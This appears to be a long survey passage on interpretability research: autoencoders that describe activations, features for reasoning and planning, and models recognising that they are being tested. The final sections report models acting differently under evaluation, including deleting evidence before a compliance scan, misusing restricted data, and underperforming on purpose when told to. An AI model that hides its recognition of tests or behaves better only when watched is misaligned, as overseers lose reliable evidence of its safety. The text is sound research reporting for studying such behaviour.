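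A better test uses information that the model's activations contain but the model can't report when it reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried three facts about writers: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book appeared, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact using 32 wordings, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every wording.

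This is good evidence that the descriptions add something, at least for a small model. But it doesn't entirely rule out guessing, because training may have made the verbalizer better than Qwen3-8B at inferring such facts from a recovered passage. The advantage also depends on which model reads the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

Another control is to subtract one model's activations from another's. If both models read the same text, this should remove much of the information about that text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a model trained to keep a Taboo word secret and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

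Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the target model changes its behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. (Similar edits to descriptions of a planned rhyme worked about half the time.)

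Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the state is correctly described as a belief about rewards. The edit might work like a new instruction in the prompt. More broadly, they object that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does. The number experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

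### Telling a true account from a close false one

An investigator usually knows the topic of a conversation and wants to choose between two explanations of what the model did. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA's description helps with that choice, using released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 real conversations, a model wrote a short true account and several rival versions that changed one or two of its claims. A judge model then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description.

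The scores run from 0%, for a judge with evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, for a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling close accounts apart when it had the descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript. It also did poorly with other readouts, scoring 19% with an activation oracle's answer and at most 7% with the logit lens. The descriptions were fairly good, however, at showing which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

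An investigator who has the transcript can answer questions like these by reading it. The more relevant test is about something the investigator can't learn from the transcript, such as why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions, then reran the model without each hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect whether it had from the activation in both models. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little from them.

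Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and the scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. In Denamganaï's test, however, a probe found this information in the activations, even though the descriptions left it out. That makes Bazzani and Mossing's explanation less likely to hold in general, though the two tests used different models and different hints.

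Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes and other odd behaviour in real conversations. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum, apparently because its parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the effect of such edits from the transcript, with or without an interpretability tool.

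Neither NLAs, activation oracles nor labelled SAE features improved the model's predictions. The result was the same for a second target model and when other models made the predictions. The tools' output usually contained both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour in question but hardly ever connected them, so the written descriptions had the same weakness as a list of feature labels. A judge found that the NLA output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

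This is a hard test of a single activation, because a cause may lie in how attention moved information between tokens. An NLA may also be more useful for finding a model's hidden goal or its suspicion that it is being tested, which later sections cover.

### Attempts to reduce invention

Better training can fix some of this. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the goal of predicting a single activation. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. The reconstructor still can't tell left from right, so its best guess is their average, which is zero. The average of all four directions is also zero, so the description earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and train it to remove the noise. A description that rules out "up" then helps the reconstructor.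 Their version kept most of the gains in useful information, while the rate of invented claims rose less.

Bazzani and Mossing let the verbalizer read 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier positions. They then added a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The verbalizer got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations, but lost little on other tests. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

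As training continued, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and which methods Qwen3-8B used for maths problems. A judge with access to the text can correct an invented name or date, but it has no way to check a sentence about the model's motives.

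## Do features track reasoning and planning, or the words that go with them?

Before answering a maths question, language models that reason at length write pages of working full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but". A feature that is active on this text could represent part of the model's reasoning, such as uncertainty about a step, or only the words. In both cases, its top-activating examples would be passages of working, and a labelling model would probably label it "reasoning".

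### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from DeepSeek that writes out long working before it answers. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, half on chat conversations and half on reasoning text. To find moments of reasoning, they compared the working of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, with standard solutions to the same problems. They then picked ten words that R1 used far more often, and gave each feature i the score

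scoreᵢ = nᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − eᵢ

Here nᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and eᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. A feature with 0.2% of the activity near the words and 0.05% elsewhere scores 0.15% if it responds equally to all ten, but −0.05% if it responds to only one of them, such as "wait". The score therefore filters out features that detect a single word, but not features that detect hesitant phrasing in general.

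Galichin and colleagues read the dashboards of the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps.

Strengthening some of these features improved the model's answers. The researchers screened all 46 on a set of maths problems, then tested ten on three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where one feature raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the best of the ten features added four correct answers. The best gains on the other two benchmarks were 2.2 and 4 percentage points.

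Some features also made the working up to 20.5% longer. Longer working could improve results even if the features only represented words, since a model that writes "wait" more often may check its work more often. But length can't fully explain the gains, because the feature with the largest gain on AIME made the working slightly shorter.

A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary model from which the reasoning model was derived, is better evidence. The researchers trained an SAE on the ordinary model processing ordinary text, then continued the training with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. None of the 46 features were present at the start, and none appeared when only the model was changed. Changing only the text produced 4% of them, while changing both produced 51% to 60%.

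A feature that only detects the word "wait" should have appeared once the ordinary model processed text full of that word. But the researchers counted a feature as present only if the new SAE had one with a similar direction, and reasoning training may have changed the directions. The training may also have given old words a new role, such as making "wait" a signal to go back and check.

### Setting features off with a few words

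Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set a stricter standard. They would accept a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three conditions:

- It is much more active on text that contains reasoning than on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
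- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words and keeps the logic.

To find candidates, they ran open models on written reasoning and on general text from the Pile, in pieces of 64 tokens, and took each feature's highest value in each piece. They then calculated

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / standard deviation

and kept the 100 features with the largest d. If a feature's highest value averages 3 on reasoning and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 1. Ma and colleagues repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset or the way of ranking features.

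The candidates clearly met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile, so that a passage about gardening might begin with "Wait". They counted a feature as at least weakly driven by tokens if the insertion raised its average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

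Between 45% and 90% of the candidates reached that threshold in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did in the other eight. Large effects, of 0.8 standard deviations or more, were less common, occurring for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations but for no more than 8% in two older Gemma 2 models.

These figures are biased toward the theory that the features track words. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the one with the strongest effect. They also compared the altered passages with the original ones, not with real reasoning, so a feature could pass the threshold and still respond much more strongly to real reasoning than to the altered passages.

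For the candidates that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini read passages that activated a feature and guessed what the feature responded to. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and rewrote the original reasoning so that it should not. Text without reasoning counted if it brought the feature to at least half of its highest value on reasoning. Rewritten reasoning counted if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and then gave a verdict.

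The study classified none of the 248 features it examined from the main configurations, and none of the 126 from the others, as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or to the formal style of "We are given".

None of the 374 features survived ten rounds of attempts to fool them, but few features of any kind would. A feature for a concrete subject would also have some counterexamples, like the coffee feature that responded to "coffin". Running the same search on features for concrete subjects would show whether reasoning is a special case.

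The models were also run on reasoning they had not generated, only 64 tokens at a time. A feature that tracks whether a model's own argument has gone wrong might need far more context. The same difficulty arises with deception, where text about lying is a poor substitute for examples of the model itself lying.

Ma and colleagues did not test the 46 features from the earlier study. They used the same SAE in two of their configurations, but chose their own candidate features by d. Inserted tokens had at least a weak effect on 77% of the candidates in one configuration and 59% in the other. These results show that activating differently on reasoning text and other text is not enough to make something a reasoning feature, though some features with that label may still be correctly labeled.

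Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B by strengthening three candidate features, one at a time, and accuracy never improved. On hard science questions with four options each, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model in some general way, and the test is weak evidence of what the features represent.

Comparing two groups of texts can also pick out a feature for an irrelevant word in other tasks. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences like Munigety's about Mary and John, and looked for features that were more active when the model named the wrong person. The feature with the largest difference had a label about cryptographic keys. In 45 of the sentences, the object being given was "the keys", and GPT-2 got 42 of those wrong.

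When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the encryption feature, accuracy on the sentences containing "keys" didn't improve; it went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was a reliable sign of the word, and the word was associated with failure, but the ablation doesn't support the conclusion that thoughts of encryption were interfering with the task.

### Why a sparsity penalty might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for words like "wait" and none for reasoning. They describe an activation during reasoning as

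h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that occurs in most reasoning, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The term g stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and the next. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b is its overall strength. All k directions are at right angles to one another.

The researchers assume that the dictionary already contains every one of these directions. Without a sparsity penalty, it would rebuild the activation perfectly, so the penalty must be responsible for anything it loses. Because the directions are at right angles, the best value for each feature doesn't depend on the others. If the activation has an amount x along some direction, the best value z for that feature minimises

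(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks every amount above λ/2 by λ/2 and sets the rest to zero.

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. The cue has a strength of 1 along a single direction, and the SAE keeps 0.75 of it however many other directions there are. The variable part has the same overall strength but is spread over k − 1 directions, so the typical amount along each is 1/√(k − 1). That is 0.25 for 16 directions and 0.0625 for 256. With 256 directions, the SAE keeps only those where the amount is more than four times the typical one.

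The ratio of the threshold to the typical amount is

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and the theorem states that the SAE keeps, on average, at most the following share of the variable part's squared length:

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

The exact share is 2[(1 + u²)Q(u) − uφ(u)], where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at u and Q is the probability of a value above u. Q(u) is at most φ(u)/u by a standard inequality, and substituting this bound for Q(u) gives Ψ(u).

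| Directions in the variable part | u | Upper bound on the share kept | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

*Share of the variable part that survives when λ/b = 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Ma and colleagues.*

The SAE keeps 56% (0.75²) of the cue's squared length in all three cases. Someone comparing reasoning with other text would then find a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning itself, and would mislabel the "wait" feature as reasoning.

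This differs from absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a general one on some words. Here the variable part is too small along each direction to be worth the penalty, and no competing feature is involved.

The theorem applies to real reasoning only if that reasoning resembles g, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. In the model, different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If they also shared a direction for, say, noticing a contradiction, the penalty would preserve that direction just as it preserves "wait". The mathematics doesn't require v₁ to be a word. Real reasoning probably also has recurring patterns, and an SAE can learn new directions for those, much as one covered the line-length curve with ten features. The theorem leaves this out because it takes the dictionary as given and does not model training.

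The result is also much weaker for SAEs that keep the K largest values and have no penalty on size. Ma and colleagues prove that the share kept is then at most

(K / (k − 1)) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With 256 directions, the formula gives about 6% for K = 1 and more than 100% for K = 20, where it rules nothing out. Ma and colleagues present the theory as a motivation for their experiments, which seems right. Nobody knows how many directions reasoning takes up in a real model.

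### Reasoning without its vocabulary

Researchers can separate reasoning from its usual words by having a model reason about one thing while it writes about another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens, which lists words an activation inclines the model to say, showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

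Nothing in the copied sentence could have suggested those words. In repeated trials with various problems, the answer hardly ever appeared in the readout unless the researchers told Claude to think about the problem. So a model can reason without using any of the vocabulary that Galichin and colleagues relied on.

In another example, the readout contained something closer to a decision. Claude read a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and then learned whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both options, but at the end of the prompt the lens mainly showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these two words reversed Claude's choice in both cases. The decision was very simple, though, and the prompt named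 both strategies. A strategy with no common name would be harder to spot.

### How an attribution graph shows a plan

Planning is easier to test for than reasoning in general, because we can predict the effect of disrupting it. If a model has already chosen a word to write later, interfering with that choice should change the words leading up to it. Anthropic's researchers found an example in 2025 using attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

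The graphs usually rely on transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input, it predicts what an MLP will add to the residual stream from what the MLP receives. Researchers run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token. They then calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later one. For two features at the same token, this is

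contribution = f_s (w_t · d_s)

where f_s and d_s are the value and direction of the source, and w_t contains the encoder weights of the target. (This leaves out a rescaling.) If the source has a value of 2 and w_t · d_s is 0.5, the source adds 1 to the target's input. Between different tokens, the contribution also passes through the attention heads, whose weights the method treats as fixed.

The researchers start from an output token and work backwards to find the features that most influence it, directly or through intermediate steps. They read these features' dashboards, label the features and group similar ones together. They then suppress or strengthen some of the features in the real model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

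In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was considering rhymes in advance, rather than writing most of the line first and looking for a rhyme at the end. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit".

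The dashboard for such a feature would not show the plan. The top-activating examples for a "rabbit" feature would be about rabbits, and the label "rabbits" would be correct. Hanna and Ameisen (2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) studied similar features in open models and noticed that these features seem simply to represent the planned word, whether or not the model is planning.

The "rabbit" feature is part of a plan because it is active at a line break, in a text that has not mentioned rabbits, and because suppressing it changes the words between the break and "rabbit". Both facts are specific to this text, so a page that summarises the feature over a corpus would not show them, and better labels can't solve this. Someone reading the active features token by token might notice "rabbit" in an odd place and guess the reason, but would need an intervention to confirm it.

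Attribution graphs often fail, too. The Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published case studies naturally come from that quarter. Making the graphs also requires a transcoder for every layer, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

### Other ways to read a planned rhyme

The Jacobian lens can find a planned rhyme without transcoders. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" and "light" directions, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

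The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change of rhyme. It happened one word before the rhyme and makes sense only as preparation for it, so "fight" must have been influencing the line before Claude reached the end. However, this is a single worked example, and the success rates for swaps on two-step factual questions don't measure how often the method works for plans.

A natural language autoencoder can state in a sentence that "rabbit" is the planned rhyme for a line. In principle, this is an advantage over a feature label or a word list, which can only contain the word. But a description of the carrot rhyme included the invented white jacket, so the wording alone would be poor evidence of a plan. Edits to such descriptions changed the rhyme only about half the time.

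### Which models plan, and when?

Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans a word only if its representation of that word has two effects. It must cause the model to write the word later, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit, which they call backward planning. Finding a future word in an activation does not prove that the model planned it, because a probe could easily predict the later numbers in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, even though continuing the sequence takes no planning.

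In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it isn't planning backward from "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", a model needs information about the noun that comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they had the information they needed. In a similar test with "is" and "are", some of them computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are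 1 dog".

To find planning features automatically, the researchers looked for features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of their ten top-activating examples. Dashboard data were therefore enough to find the features once the researchers knew which word to look for and where.

Ablating these features made the larger models worse at choosing "an". On sentences where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance, but multiplying random features by five did not. These interventions had little effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default and requires no plan.

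The planning features seem to influence the choice of article mostly through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", as one would expect if the model works back from the noun to the article. Alternatively, the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly because their directions are similar. To test this, the researchers strengthened the planning features while holding all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker.

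The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. According to its attribution graphs, it usually began the second line with little information about how the line would end. Near the end, features for approaching the end of a line caused attention heads to attend to the last word of the first line and retrieve its sound. The model then produced a word with that sound.

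Hanna and Ameisen steered the sound features at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. In the larger models, the new rhyme appeared in up to 40% of couplets, so the features cause the rhyme. To test for backward planning, they took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete them. The model produced the new rhyme equally well after both, although it should have done better after the steered line if that line had prepared for the rhyme.

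This test is fairly crude, since many unfinished lines could end in many different words. The researchers also found some signs of shorter plans, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered with features like this in stories, larger models built a suitable phrase around the word more often than smaller ones, but still in a minority of cases.

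Gemma 2 2B, which is even smaller than most of these models, seems to have improvised the second line of the carrot couplet. Nainani and colleagues gave it the same first line, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To detect planning, they looked for SAE features that promoted a word the model would write later, and subtracted each feature's direction at an early position. They counted a feature as part of a plan if subtracting it changed the next token and at least one token on the way to the later word, and also made the later word disappear. No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last position, where they combined with features for the sound of the rhyme and for the idea of having to do something.

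They then applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. The test indicated planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python has the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model had just written "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket without specifying what to sort by.

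I would expect some false positives among the 13.

 

In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the test traced the plan to write "(n+2)" back to a feature on the word "find" in the instructions. The model cannot look ahead and had apparently not yet read what it was supposed to find, so this feature can hardly have contained a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature changed the program the model wrote, but a feature can influence later text without representing a goal. The test also depends on strong steering, and Nainani and colleagues excluded the cases where steering turned the output into nonsense.

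An earlier version of the same model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In some of its failures, it seemed to be planning for the wrong token. On one task, suppressing a feature for a competing token led it to the correct formula. If so, a model can plan badly, and investigators should not treat signs of planning as signs of competence.

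Size is probably not the only factor. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where planning information sits as a model processes text and whether it moves, and concludes that a distinct planning site forms only in models of particular sizes and designs. A model can represent the necessary information without forming such a site. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found no general planning mechanism in the Qwen models, which seem to have learned to plan separately for each task, starting with those that were common and useful in training.

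### Plans that span many steps

None of these studies reads out a plan that covers many steps of an agent's work. The plans they found span a few words, a line of verse or part of a short program, and each ends in a specific token that researchers can look for. An agent's plan to finish a task without running the tests has no such token, because it could lead to dozens of different commands.

For cases like this, Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the attribution graph from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find that direction, for example with a probe or by subtracting average activations. The graph could then show what led to the action, but it would still cover only one moment in a long transcript.

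The Qwen results are only weak evidence that today's agents don't make longer plans. Qwen-3 14B is a small model by current standards, and planning improved with size. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning ahead should be more useful.

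To show that an agent had a plan at step 3 for something it did at step 40, researchers would need to find a representation of the goal at step 3, suppress it, and check whether the steps in between changed. This test could still miss a plan, because an agent can reread its notes and work out what to do next at each step, so no single activation need contain the whole plan.

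## Does a model's recognition that it is being tested show up inside it?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for example that it is a language model and that a company is training it. A model has evaluation awareness, which is one part of situational awareness, when it represents its current situation as a test rather than ordinary use, whether or not its output mentions this.

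A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, reports that models that say they are in a test rarely go on to do anything harmful. Researchers could discard those runs and study the rest, but if a model sometimes recognises a test without saying so, the remaining runs still make it look safer than it is.

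Models' awareness of being tested has already made test results harder to use. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because, according to the system card quoted by Willison, the model often identified these scenarios as tests. It probably recognised them in other runs too, the card says.

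Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because a question such as "Does this look like a test?" may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*).

### Features that changed during training

The best evidence that a feature dictionary can reveal evaluation awareness comes from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic's researchers compared the finished model with a copy saved early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They did not browse dashboards for a feature labelled "being tested".

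They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and checked that it worked about equally well on copies from different stages. Then they ran both copies on the same texts and ranked the features by

change = average value in the finished model − average value in the early copy

Suppose a feature for business emails has an average activation of 5.0 in both copies, while a feature for fake content rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The business email feature ranks first by activation, but the fake content feature ranks first by change. Comparing the copies can therefore help researchers find a feature they would otherwise have missed, even if its label is no better.

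Some of the texts were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting and apparently unobserved chance to misbehave. On one set, the feature that increased most was "Fake or suspicious content". On the blackmail scenarios, it was "Machine-generated text", followed by "Rationalism and AI safety", which activates on text from websites such as LessWrong. "Fictional content and entities" ranked seventh. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and on random chat questions the largest increases were in features for chat formatting. For the first set of honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the increases cannot have come from the model's own remarks about a test.

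This is the main counterexample to the claim that feature methods always miss abstract content. The dictionary contained relevant features, and their dashboards were good enough for people to interpret them. But the researchers had to label all four features by hand and pick them out of lists that also included "Colons after JSON field names in schemas". On scenarios about financial crime, the feature that increased most was for sexual roleplay.

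None of the four features clearly means "I am being tested", either. "Machine-generated text" might be active simply because a machine wrote the scenario.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

The researchers tested whether these representations affect behaviour by steering the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four above and "Living in a simulation or dream". They made the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario".

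| Scenarios | Runs that mentioned a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0 of 100 | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 of 50 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | None | None |

*Effects of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic.*

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced these mentions less and caused no misaligned actions, so strong suppression alone does not explain the results. The random features are a less exact control for the four directions made from prompts, because those had different strengths.

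In one honeypot test, the model works for a company and has been sharing its proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a log. The model normally refuses to delete it, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction that represents being in a test, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unstated recognition of the test contributed to the refusal, although Anthropic notes that suppressing the direction may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

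Another example is harder to explain that way. When the "Fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that this violated the policy, so it evidently still understood the rule. A direction could also contain some of the model's ethical restraint along with its recognition of tests. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' examples refer to good or bad behaviour.

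In most of the added misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test mainly reminds the model of its principles, and found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed. Their absence is only weak reassurance, because such features activated unreliably when models lied in the Secret Agenda game.

Steering shows what a direction can do but not how much it matters in normal use, so the researchers ran the early copy ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among runs that never mentioned a test, the four features predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance.

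Evaluation awareness also doesn't explain all of Sonnet 4.5's good results. Even when researchers suppressed the most effective direction, it misbehaved no more than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the synthetic honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use.

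### What probes for evaluation awareness detect

Researchers can use a probe to look for evaluation awareness without a feature dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed by a yes or no answer. They subtracted the average activation on one answer from the average on the other and used the difference as a direction for "test".

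The researchers then tested the probe on prompts from a dataset for distinguishing tests from real use. It had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length. Probes trained on five other sets of examples scored between 0.642 and 0.829. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test data to pick the best of 80 layers for each probe.

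The yes-or-no probe also transferred best to other benchmarks and real user requests. On four sets of deception tests, it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests. But it misclassified some real requests, such as one to find the three least common values in a list. This request looks like a benchmark question, and the probe may have been detecting only that resemblance.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy may reflect the prompts' layout rather than any understanding of the context. It examined this problem in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting prompts in different formats and matching their lengths. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), even a direction designed to contain no information about evaluation recovered much of the published scores. The paper also argues against comparing models by such scores, because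 they depend on how the experimenter words the prompts used to build the probe.

Models may still contain a signal of whether they are being tested. Researchers can separate it from the prompt's format by training probes on real requests written like benchmark questions and benchmark questions written like real requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that Devbunova found such a signal with a design of this kind, although ordinary probes had mostly tracked format.

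Probes may also fail to predict what a model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated prompts from an honesty benchmark from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But across 1,000 benchmark prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and how clearly the model wrote that it was being tested never exceeded 0.19.

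A low correlation here is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because the models made even an ambiguous remark about a test in at most 6% of responses. If 5% of responses contain such a remark, a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would still get a correlation of only about 0.38. The more serious problem is that the probe did no better than random directions in four of the six models.

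Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "test", which made three of them talk about tests more. They also compared training stages of the Olmo 3 models and found that the base models already separated tests from chats, though less well than the models did after instruction training.

Nguyen and colleagues found little evidence that their probe's direction affects behaviour. They told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with SAE features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which also amounts to a recovery of about 22%. The features may simply have disrupted the instruction enough to make Llama guess. A sentence in the prompt saying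 the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

### Counting unspoken recognition

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can describe a model's recognition that it is being tested without using a prompt or probe that mentions a test. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail without saying it suspected anything, while an NLA described its activations with phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

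Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in the NLA descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rate was under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations. It was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned being tested in those runs.

To get these rates, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grading model then checked each description for references to a test or benchmark. A transcript counted as positive if at least one of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

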